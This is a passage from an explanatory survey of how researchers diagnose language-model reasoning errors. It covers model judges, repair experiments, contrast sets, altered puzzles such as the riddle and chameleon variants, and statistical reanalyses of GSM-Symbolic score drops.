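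Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model do it. Gull and colleagues tested four such models by planting errors in 120 correct solutions. In 60, they changed one digit of an intermediate result, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule but left every number alone. For example, they changed the formula for a channel's hydraulic radius from A/P (flow area divided by wetted perimeter) to P/A, but kept the correct calculation, 6.48/7.5 = 0.864.

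| Judge | Misstated rules caught | Changed digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

None of the judges raised a false alarm when they saw the same steps without the planted errors. But they missed most of the misstated rules, so in a study that relied on these judges, slips could seem more common than conceptual errors even if the two were equally frequent. Automatic checks of the numbers caught none of the misstated rules because the numbers were right.

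The test may exaggerate the problem. A solution that gives P/A but divides the area by the perimeter still uses the right rule, so a judge could reasonably decline to call this a conceptual error. A conceptual error that leads to a wrong answer usually also produces wrong numbers, which a judge with the correct solution can spot. People labelled the 137 wrong answers, so this problem doesn't affect them.

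Yang and Li found that a model judge was more lenient than a person when checking which kind of error an answer contained. They had GPT-5 write 100 wrong answers, each with a requested kind of error. One of the researchers judged that 18% of the answers did not match the request, while GPT-5 judged that only 8% did not. For structural blindness, the figures were 50% and 20%. GPT-5 may favour its own work, but this small trial can't show whether a different model would be stricter.

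The errors a model judge detects also depend on its prompt. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, altered chains of thought about moral questions with pictures by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. A model judge detected 31% of the missing steps when asked generally to find errors, and 79% when the prompt listed and defined the kinds of error. With either prompt, it also reported errors in 20% of the intact chains. Asking specifically about missing steps raised their detection to 90%, but the judge then reported errors in half of the intact chains. Detection of contradictions and invented details changed little between prompts.

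Missing steps are hard to spot because the text contains no wrong statement to identify. When Park and colleagues ran a judge five times on each chain, it caught contradictions every time but missing steps in only 28.4% of its attempts. People also found fewer of the missing steps (39%) than of the contradictions (69%). Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention, so these rates may not carry over to mathematics, where leaving out a step often makes the answer wrong. Still, Wei and colleagues found a single missing step in 22% of LaMDA's wrong answers, and the size of that category could depend heavily on the judge's prompt.

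Even finding the faulty steps is difficult in long solutions. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 200 solutions to advanced competition problems in which people had marked every wrong step. It scored the judges by balanced F1, which is high only if a judge both flags most of the wrong steps and leaves most of the right ones alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. A single copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b did worse than Opus, but a panel of three copies that compared their findings did better. These scores measure only whether a judge identified the wrong steps, so a judge could score well while misexplaining every error.

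### Testing a label with a repair

Labelling an error is a hypothesis about its cause, which researchers can test by trying a repair. A calculator should help if the model's main trouble is arithmetic, and supplying a formula should help if the model lacks it.

Wei and colleagues ran an early version of this test, using a program to recalculate every equation in LaMDA's working and carry the corrected results forward. Their labels suggested that this would fix 8% of the wrong answers and raise the model's score by about 7 points. The score rose by about half that, from 14.3% to 17.3% or 17.8% (the paper gives both figures). The prediction was based on just four of 50 sampled answers, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

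Gull and colleagues tried three repairs: adding the governing equations to the question, offering the model a tool for running Python code, and turning on its reasoning. The table gives each model's score before the repair and the change in points. Scores for the same model differ slightly because the tests used different problem sets.

| Repair | Model | Score before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
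| Equations supplied | gpt-oss-20b | 81.0 | +6.8 |
| Equations supplied | GPT-5.4 mini | 85.3 | −1.6 |
| Equations supplied | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.0 | +0.9 |
| Code tool offered | GPT-5.4 mini | 86.2 | −0.3 |
| Code tool offered | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.2 | +1.0 |
| Reasoning turned on | GPT-5.4 mini | 85.2 | +11.8 |
| Reasoning turned on | Gemma 4 26B | 87.2 | +7.0 |
| Reasoning turned on | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.8 | +3.8 |

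The equations clearly helped only gpt-oss-20b, which had the most conceptual errors, so this result fits the experts' labels. But part of the gain came from fewer empty responses. On the problems it answered both times, the model gained only 4.4 points. It may have needed fewer tokens to find a method with the equations in the question, or it may have finished more often by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 had almost no room to improve, so its result is weak evidence either way.

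The results with the code tool are harder to reconcile with the experts' labels. The experts attributed 29 of GPT-5.4 mini's 39 wrong answers to calculation, but giving the model a tool that calculates reliably did not change its score. This may be because the model used the tool on only 18% of the problems. Gull and colleagues note that they tested the effect of offering the tool, not requiring it. If GPT-5.4 mini had to do all its arithmetic in code and still made as many mistakes, that would be good evidence against the labels.

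With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini recovered about four-fifths of the points it had lost. It received no new information, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. This agrees with the experts' finding that few of its errors were conceptual. The recovery doesn't confirm that the rest were calculation errors, because longer reasoning can also correct a wrong choice of formula. There is some sign that the model's arithmetic improved, though. In a smaller test, the share of its correct answers with an arithmetic mistake in the working fell from 12.5% to 6.7%.

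A reminder in the prompt can also reduce errors. Yoshida and colleagues wrote a short checklist based on the most common classes of error and added it to the prompt. One item was "Have the prerequisites for the theorems and formulas used been verified?" The checklist contains no mathematics, but it produced a statistically significant rise in scores, with gains in three families of models. If it stops a model from misapplying a theorem, the model must have known the theorem's conditions and failed to check them. But a higher overall score doesn't show which errors the checklist prevented, and it may have helped just by making the models write more. Labelling the remaining wrong answers again would show whether misapplied theorems had become rarer.

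Wang and colleagues tested whether a model judge's diagnoses help to correct errors. They had Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super solve problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, then retry 877 solutions in which their panel of judges had found a fault. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong with them and how serious the fault was. The diagnoses helped, but they may have done so by giving away part of the correct method. Comparing them with plausible but false diagnoses of the same steps would show how much of the gain depends on naming the right cause.

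## What do contrast sets reveal that single questions cannot?

Suppose an evaluator edits the marble problem so that the first marble goes back in the bag. The right answer changes from 3/10 to 9/25. A model that treats all draws as independent will answer 9/25 to both versions. Someone who asked only the edited question would think the model understood the problem, and someone who asked only the original might think the error was a slip. Asking both questions makes the mistake much clearer, because the model gives the same answer whether or not the marble goes back.

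A contrast set consists of a test item and slightly edited versions of it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed adding such sets to existing tests because ordinary test questions often contain patterns that let a model succeed without the intended ability. For example, in one collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear when the second sentence follows from the first. A model can learn to use these words as a clue, and more questions from the same writers would probably contain the same clue. A small edit can change the right answer while leaving the clue in place.

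### How experts build and score a contrast set

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who wrote a test also write its contrast sets. The writers list the abilities the test should measure, pick some of its items, and edit each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. They don't look at any model's answers while editing, so that the set doesn't target the quirks of one model. Most edits took one to three minutes.

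The main score is contrast consistency, the percentage of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. The table shows five of the ten tests that Gardner and colleagues extended. The DROP scores include credit for partly correct answers.

| Test | Task | Original items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
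| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Judge whether a sentence about two photos is true | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Decide which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

These scores are dated, since they come from small models that researchers had trained separately for each task. The researchers themselves also answered samples from four of the tests and scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so the edits hadn't made the questions much harder for people.

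Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that passing a contrast set can't prove competence, since nobody can write every possible edit of a question.

### Why low consistency is not proof of a gap

Contrast consistency, the share of question pairs in which a model answers both questions correctly, can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. If the answer to one question in each pair is yes and the answer to the other is no, a model that always replies "yes" gets 50% of the questions right but 0% of the pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets 50% of the questions right on average, but it gets 25% of the pairs.

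A model that understands the concept but makes unrelated slips on one question in five will get every question right in only 41% of four-question sets (0.8⁴). Because unrelated errors alone can produce such a low score, an evaluator should compare the observed share of fully correct sets with the share those errors would produce. If the observed share is much lower, the model may be giving the same answer whatever the edit. A much higher share means that the errors cluster in particular sets.

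The UD English result is of the first kind. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the program's errors had been unrelated, its consistency would have been about 0.647 × 0.460 = 30%, but it was 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program mostly had a fixed preference for one of the two words and did not use the rest of the phrase.

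Errors can also cluster on particular questions. *BrainBench* repeats each of its 100 trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was right in 80.3% of runs, and it got 74.0% of the questions right every time. If its errors had fallen randomly across ten runs per question, it would have got only 11% of the questions right every time. The paper also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which implies three runs per question, but the figure would then still be only 52%. Most of the failures therefore came from questions that the model got wrong repeatedly. Random slips can't explain this pattern, but either a missing concept or a misleading phrase could.

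### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

An evaluator could replace the marbles with raffle tickets, which leaves the answer at 3/10. Like a reworded prompt, this tests whether the wording caused the result. But a model that repeats a memorised 3/10 also passes. If the evaluator instead changes the question so that the first marble is put back in the bag, the correct answer changes and that model gets it wrong.

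A model may also fail after an edit that changes the answer because the new question is harder. Using both answer-changing and answer-keeping edits helps separate these explanations. If the model handles the answer-keeping edits but fails when the answer changes, the failure isn't simply a result of editing the text.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) automated this comparison for logic problems. They translated each problem into symbols, changed an operator, such as "or" to "and", and used a solver to find the edited problem's answer. A language model then translated the edited line back into English. On the FOLIO problem set, Google's Gemma3-27B scored 3.6 points higher after edits that kept the answer and 23.3 points lower after edits that changed it.

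Thatikonda and colleagues suspected that the models were repeating familiar answers. When the right answer changed, Gemma3-27B gave the old one 27.5% of the time, and the rates for the other six models ranged from 15.9% to 42.0%. The researchers treated any rate significantly above 10% as a sign of such repetition. But FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that guessed at random would give the old one about a third of the time. The drop in accuracy is real, but these rates are weak evidence that memory caused it.

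Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 350 families of five questions. In one family, the original question gives the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Another version replaces the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining). One asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet", which has the same answer as the original, and one asks whether the ground is not wet, which has the opposite answer. The version in the passive voice is a control that changes the wording but not the logic.

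With reasoning off, GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but only 60.3% of the complete families. It got both the original and the passive version right 98.7% of the time, but only 72.4% when the original was paired with the backwards rule and 84.6% when it was paired with the double negation. The errors therefore came from particular logical forms rather than from rewording in general. Prompting the model to think step by step barely helped, raising the share of complete families it got right to 61.7%, but setting its reasoning effort to high raised that share to 85.4%, so the model already had much of the logical ability.

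The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% overall both with reasoning off and with it on high, but its consistency changed sharply on two kinds of question family. It rose from 50% to 94% on families about stacked negations and fell from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some". With reasoning on high, the model got 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions wrong, each time by answering "Cannot be determined" and never by confusing yes with no. This pattern suggests that the model does understand these words, although an evaluator who saw only the drop in consistency might conclude that it doesn't.

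Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging, but the answer key may also be wrong. In modern logic, "all A are B" doesn't imply "some A are B", because there may be no A. If any of the questions depend on that step, "Cannot be determined" is the correct answer to them and was wrongly marked as an error. Gu and Chen checked the questions by hand but did not measure agreement between independent readers, so someone should check these items before drawing conclusions about the model.

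### Edits that break the solution method

A model can respond to an edit to a problem and still apply a method that no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. Twelve PhD students wrote two edited versions of each. One kept the original solution method, usually by changing only the numbers, as GSM-Symbolic does with simpler arithmetic problems. The other changed the problem so that this method failed. Both versions stayed close to the original text and had new answers, so a model could not succeed by repeating the original answer. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the 18 models, all of which wrote out their steps.

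| Model | Original | Method still works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The last column can reflect harder mathematics as well as the misuse of old methods, because the edits that broke the method usually also made the problem harder. Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the written solutions. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table give a presentation, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, and consecutive presenters must sit next to each other. The answer is now 1/36, because the second presenter must sit in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that the order mattered, but then reduced the problem to three people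 in a row and answered 1/12.

When the researchers ran this problem 20 times, the model got it right in half of the runs, so it could use the new condition. Only 30% of its mistakes were of the kind just described. From a sample of 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimate that memorised methods caused about 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. By these rough estimates, most of the errors had other causes.

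Worked examples can make this problem worse. When the prompt included the original problem and its solution, nearly all the models did better on edited problems that the same method could still solve. When the edit made that method fail, the example helped with some problems but misled the models on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall.

### Altered versions of famous puzzles

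Other researchers make a well-known puzzle easier or even trivial. If a model fails the easier version, difficulty can't be the reason. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese test with 158 pairs of text problems. In one original, two cars drive towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model must calculate when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% and 22.7%.

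In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine models, including some from early 2026, and on 100 people. In one of their 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The table gives percentages.

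| Who answered | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

In 90.8% of errors on the altered riddles, the models' answers assumed a trick that wasn't there. Extended thinking was off and the models had to explain each answer in one sentence, so they might do better if they could reason at greater length. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well under the same conditions.

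### Missing concept, recalled solution or corrected typo?

Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to lack the concept of Monday following Sunday. The model may instead recall the famous solution without detecting that it no longer fits. It may detect the change but treat it as a typo and answer the question the user probably meant. Or the altered item may be badly written. These explanations predict different results when an evaluator changes the test.

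| Explanation | Same logic in an unfamiliar story | Instruction to take the wording literally | People given the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Model still fails | Model still fails | Mostly succeed |
| Recalled solution | Model improves | Model may improve | Succeed if they don't know the original |
| Corrected typo | Model improves | Model improves | May make the same correction |
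| Flawed item | Depends on whether the flaw remains | Depends on the flaw | Disagree or fail |

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, used a famous puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle becomes trivial, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon. The researchers then rewrote this easy version as an unfamiliar story about football fans who change teams when they meet.

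On 64 such puzzles, all nine models did better with the new story than with the easy version of the famous one. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, o1's from 50% to 59%, and o3's from 75% to 80%, so the models could handle the logic of some puzzles that they failed in the familiar setting. But o1 still got 41% of the new stories wrong. Those failures are better candidates for a conceptual gap, because neither recall nor a corrected typo easily explains them.

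The new story can't separate recall from typo correction, because both depend on the famous puzzle, which the story removes. Fascendini and colleagues have more direct evidence of recall. The more closely a model could reproduce an original riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. But memory isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and got far more of the altered ones right.

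The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) treats sticking to a learned pattern after the context has changed as a fundamental failure in its own right, similar to weak impulse control in people. That description is reasonable, but it concerns a different ability from the one the puzzle tests, so teaching the days of the week to a model that fails this way would not help.

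To test the typo explanation, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0%. When the prompt also included the original puzzle and its solution, o1 reached 49.4%. DeepSeek-R1 improved much less, from 22.7% to 26.3% and then 29.0%. Some of o1's failures were therefore not conceptual, since telling it how to read the question fixed them. The remaining failures could still come from recall, because a model told to read literally may still miss the change.

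Such an instruction can also do harm. It cut Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and the researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, such as by refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness. An evaluator should therefore run the originals with the same instruction. On the 32 altered problems that have no solution, a model may also take "guaranteed to be correct" to mean that a solution exists. GPT-4.5 scored 13.1% on these problems without the instruction, 30.6% with it, and 58.1% when the prompt also showed another problem that had no solution.

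Some items are flawed however the model reads them. Yan and colleagues report that o1 also failed the car problem in English, but their translation has the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars driving towards each other. The Chinese original isn't ambiguous in this way. The expected answer to an altered riddle about when Christmas ends is 25 December, although many churches celebrate it into January. Fascendini and colleagues found during marking that several riddles had more than one valid answer. Accepting those answers raised people's score on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%.

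People scored 80.5% on the altered riddles, so most of those items are answerable. This doesn't show that people are better than models at resisting a remembered answer, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. A fairer comparison would test people who had first learned the original solutions.

Checking how the chain of thought handles the edited detail can help an evaluator choose between the explanations. *MedEinst* (2026) makes this check on medical cases that contain evidence against the diagnosis a model is likely to predict. Some chains omit the evidence. Others include it but reach the most likely diagnosis without testing it, and others explain it away with an invented mechanism. A chain that describes the edited detail as a probable typo would support the charitable reading. Omitting the detail fits recall better, although a chain can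 leave out things that influenced the answer.

Reading the chain of thought also reveals correct answers that the model reached through poor reasoning. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes but used the argument from the famous version. It showed that the usual proof of impossibility no longer applied and concluded that the chameleons could all become maroon, without ever pairing the purple ones with the yellow ones.

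## Do score drops on rewritten arithmetic problems show missing reasoning?

A controlled variant is a problem rewritten to change one chosen feature while keeping the rest fixed. If a model can solve a school problem about 31 toy blocks but not the same problem about 71, it may have memorised the original without learning how to solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 language models on such variants and took the drops in score as a sign that the models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". Other researchers have since challenged both the statistics and the problems.

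### Turning 100 problems into 5,000

The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. In one problem, a child has some building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and the solver must find how many bouncy balls in a tube bring the total to 62 toys. The template gives a range for each number and requires the parts to add up to the total. A program filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 problems that need the same steps as the originals. Each prompt included eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

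Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the 100 originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals were in the models' training data.

They also added a clause to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and called this version NoOp, short for "no operation". In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage correct for six of the models.

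| Model | Original problems | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

Some models did not regain the lost accuracy even when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and turn statements into operations without understanding them.

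### Are the drops larger than chance?

The score on the original questions is imprecise because there are only 100 of them. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 85% of 100 questions, this is about 3.6 percentage points, so the model's underlying accuracy could plausibly be up to 7 points higher or lower. Many of the reported drops are smaller than that.

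Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a significance test, but it treated the score on the original problems as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post in ICLR Blogposts by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, allowed for the uncertainty in both scores. By this test, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. A difference is "significant" here if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled one model from each of seven groups, they found weak evidence of a general drop.

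Two of those four significant results are doubtful. The original results list the same score on the variants, 25.6 ± 3.25, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, and the two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score. These duplicates look like copying errors, and they produce Gemma-7b's 24.4-point fall and Llama3-8b's 13.6-point rise. In a later rerun, Gemma-7b fell by 0.3 points and Llama3-8b by 7.6.

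In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. But they argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every version that differs only in the names, and that Gemma2-9b does not. This is a fair criticism of the model's reliability, but harmless changes to a prompt's format can also change a model's answers, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that the model lacks a concept.

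The rerun comes from Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They tested 20 of the original models, all open-weight, and allowed for differences in difficulty between the questions. Fifty variants of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the problem hard will probably fail most of them. Researchers who study language have a similar difficulty when people respond to the same words or sentences, and they often deal with it by using a mixed model. In the usual shorthand, the one Długosz and colleagues used is Correct ~ Variant + (1 | question), which stands for:

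log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · Variant + u

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a rewritten one. The random effect, u, is a separate adjustment for each of the 100 questions, so a hard question starts from a lower chance of success. β₁ measures how much rewriting a question changes the odds of a right answer. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that rewriting halves the odds, so a 75% chance of success (odds of 3 to 1) would become 60% (1.5 to 1). To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on a new random sample drawn from the 100 questions.

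Eight of the 20 language models had a significant drop in score. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

A non-significant drop isn't evidence that there was no drop, though. In this rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Comparing each original problem with its own variants makes the test more sensitive than the 3.6-point standard error suggests, but the results are still imprecise. For Google's gemma-2-27b-it, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14, a severe drop, to 1.81, an improvement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 7.1 points, which counts as non-significant, while Mistral's mathematics model, Mathstral, fell by 6.9, which counts as significant.

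The 19 drops are also not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If the originals are easier than their variants, every model will tend to do better on them, whether or not it has seen them before.

### The shift to larger numbers

The variants do contain larger numbers. The original toy problem has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and a total of 62 toys, but the template requires a total of at least 100. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got a negative number and answered that the problem contained an error.

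Mirzadeh and colleagues counted the digits in the answers and wrote that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the questions and found a clear shift toward larger numbers in the variants. At the cutoff where the variants and the original questions differ most, the share of numbers below the cutoff is 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

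To control for this, they gave each question a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The load is about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for the variant with 238 toys. The fuller formula, Correct ~ Variant + digit load + (1 | question), estimates how much rewriting changes the odds of success for the same question and digit load. The table covers the eight models with a significant drop.

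| Model | Original problems | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with digit load controlled | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
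| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

As Długosz and colleagues write, controlling for large numbers accounts for the statistical significance of the score drops in half of the cases. However, larger numbers explain a substantial part of the drop itself only in Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, the odds ratio hardly changed with the control, although the p-value rose just above 5%.

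Other evidence also suggests that the effect of larger numbers depends on the model. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, too little to explain the 7.9-point drop they measured for the model. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger ranges in the toy problem would lower the chance of doing all its sums correctly by 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

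Długosz and colleagues think arithmetic failures should not count as reasoning errors. But they also cite work by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers often made a model's reasoning worse, even when an external tool did the calculations. Controlling for the size of the numbers may therefore remove some reasoning failures along with the arithmetic errors.

### What four other prompts suggest

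Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models four more prompts, each with the same eight example problems but differently written solutions. One only rewords the solutions. Another, the structured prompt, also lists the given quantities and states what to find before solving. With the two code prompts, one simple and one structured, the model writes a short Python function, which a computer runs. Five of the eight models had no significant drop with any of the new prompts.

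The table gives the change in score from the originals to the variants, in percentage points, for the five models discussed below. An asterisk marks a change that is significant before correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3* | −8.0* | −17.0* | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| gemma-2b | −7.0* | −10.1* | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
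| gemma-2-9b | −7.9* | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9* | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6* | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

The clearest case is phi-2. With the simple code prompt, its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its score on the originals rose only from 60% to 63%. A correct program needs a correct setup, so the model's main trouble with the variants was probably arithmetic. Some of the gain may not come from better arithmetic, because phi-2 left many questions unanswered with the original prompt but not with the other two prose prompts. It also made errors that weren't arithmetic. In one problem, a car costs $13 for the first paid hour and twice that for each later hour, and the customer pays for five hours. phi-2 doubled the price every hour and continued to at least the forty-sixth hour.

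Długosz and colleagues suggest that gemma-2b has trouble tracking which number belongs to which object. Its score drop disappeared with the structured prompt, which has the model write this down. But its score on the variants was only 3.6 points higher than with the reworded prompt, and its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%. If the structure had mainly helped the model track quantities, its score on the originals should have risen too.

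The structured prompt helped gemma-2-9b more, raising its score on the variants from 61.1% to 71.2% and on the originals from 69% to 72%. Yet Długosz and colleagues attribute the drops for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral to patterns learnt in training. They reason that both models had a significant drop only with the original prompt, that large numbers had no significant effect on either model with that prompt, and that they found no other explanation. The argument is weak because gemma-2-9b still lost 5.5 points with the reworded prompt, and 100 originals may be too few to confirm a drop of that size. Mathstral's score on the originals fell from 82% to 73% with the reworded prompt. This could mean that familiar wording helped it recall the solutions, or just that it works better in a familiar format.

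Llama-3-8B's low scores with the two prose prompts are a prompting artefact, because the model had trouble with the format itself. Its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded prompt and 16% with the structured one, and many of its replies were empty. Długosz and colleagues compare this to people doing worse when they attempt two tasks at once. But it scored 48% and 49% with the code prompts, which also demand an unusual format, so the layout of the prose prompts may have led it to stop before answering.

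The researchers acknowledge that these profiles are guesses based on the models' behaviour and may reflect how common each format was in the training data. They tested no proprietary models and none with more than 27 billion parameters.

### What is known about irrelevant clauses

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops. Chance can't explain those drops, since Ivanova and colleagues found a significant one in every model they tested. The main question is whether the clauses are really irrelevant, since a reader might reasonably wonder why a problem mentions five small kiwis if they make no difference.

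Apple never released the NoOp problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting clause for each of 945 usable problems, following the published examples. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then solved the problems, and their scores dropped by close to the original amount. GPT-5.5 judged whether a reasonable solver might use each clause, and kept only the 117 problems where it decided one would not. It rejected a clause stating that some three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the score, but accepted one stating that some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. On the 117 problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

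This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop in the reconstruction, but weaker evidence that these models reliably ignore irrelevant information. With only 117 problems, the test could miss a drop of 3 or 4 points. The filter may also have removed clauses that are irrelevant but tempting, and left the ones that are easy to ignore. A second model that judged the clauses kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only modestly (κ = 0.32). With the second model's selection, the remaining drop was again indistinguishable from zero. Having people solve the same problems would show more directly which clauses mislead a careful reader.

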